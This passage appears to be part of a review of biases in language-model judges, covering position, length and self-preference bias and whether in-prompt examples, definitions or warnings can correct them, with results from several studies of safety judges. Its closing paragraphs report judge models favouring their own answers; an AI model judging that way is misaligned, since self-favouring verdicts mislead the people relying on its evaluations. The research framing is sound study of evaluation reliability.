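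In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave small Qwen3 models three, five or seven graded comparisons as examples. With seven, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose by an average of 4.5 points across four categories. The gain was largest, from 60.1% to 69.4%, on difficult chat comparisons, where the researchers think judges often rely on surface features. They tested position and length bias only without examples, so the study doesn't show whether examples affect either bias. In those tests, letting the model reason before its verdict raised its consistency from 83.4% to 91.3% for position and from 73.9% to 83.5% for length.

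Yang and colleagues used four examples in the prompt for a related task, detecting whether another judge's verdict was biased. A model they trained for this task did better than models given the four examples, whether or not the examples included reasoning. When they trained a detector on bias labels alone, it tended to learn shortcuts, such as treating the shorter answer as the right one. Examples in a prompt could have the same effect if the shorter answer won in all of them.

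To avoid this, a developer could choose examples in which the winner is the longer text about half the time and comes first about half the time. Four examples are enough to include each combination of length and position once. Whether such a set would reduce length bias is unknown.

### When information in the prompt changes a verdict

Examples can correct a bias only if the prompt can outweigh what the judge learned in training. The table shows when the prompt outweighed training in Alloula and colleagues' tests of safety judges.

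| What they added or changed | Effect on the verdicts |
|---|---|
| Explanation of slang or events from after July 2024 | F1 rose by 0.06 on average |
| Explanation of regional terms that most judges probably knew | No consistent improvement |
| Explanation that belonged to a different request | No notable loss |
| The usual definition of "unsafe", compared with no definition | Accuracy within 0.02 |
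| A changed definition of "unsafe" | About 5% of verdicts changed, where over 15% should have |
| The same changed definitions, with the classes named "1" and "2" | More than twice as many verdicts changed |

The explanations changed more verdicts when a request contained rare words, which the judges had probably seldom seen in training. This suggests that information helps most where the judge has no strong prior. In the multilingual collection, the judges kept over 70% of their verdicts whatever explanation they received. The explanations did not change which verdicts were correct, and a judge should keep its correct verdicts, so this figure alone does not show that the judges were rigid.

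The changed definitions are stronger evidence. One treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another treated even neutral information about a sensitive subject as unsafe. Under these definitions, the judges' accuracy fell by up to 0.15. The judges could interpret such rules, since most of them correctly applied an absurd one under which only ball sports were unsafe. But Claude models and the small model Tiny Aya still misjudged 15% to 45% of texts that were dangerous by ordinary standards and had nothing to do with ball sports.

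If the same holds for graded examples, they should correct a bias easily only where the judge has no strong preference. Position may be such a case, since an answer is no better for coming first, and three examples were enough to reverse GPT-3.5's preference. A badly chosen set of examples could therefore also create a position bias.

A preference for long answers is probably more ingrained, because longer answers often do contain more and training may have rewarded them. Warnings about length have little effect, which fits this view. But warnings can work against other learned preferences. When Yin and colleagues added invented citations to wrong answers, a warning raised Gemma's accuracy from 51.0% to 74.8%. Neutral class names might also weaken a preference for length, as they did for the judges' standards of safety, but Alloula and colleagues did not test this.

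Self-preference is also hard to correct with examples. The prompt normally doesn't say who wrote either answer, so an example in which another model's answer wins doesn't show that authorship was the reason for the judge's earlier mistakes. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning reduced self-preference in some cases but seemed to increase it in Qwen models.

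*Breaking the Mirror* (2025) reduced unjustified self-preference by changing the model's activations instead of its prompt. It counts the biased verdicts that a method corrects and the correct verdicts that it preserves, including those in which the judge's own answer was better. A test of examples in the prompt would need both counts, because examples in which the judge's own answers always lose could teach the judge to underrate them.
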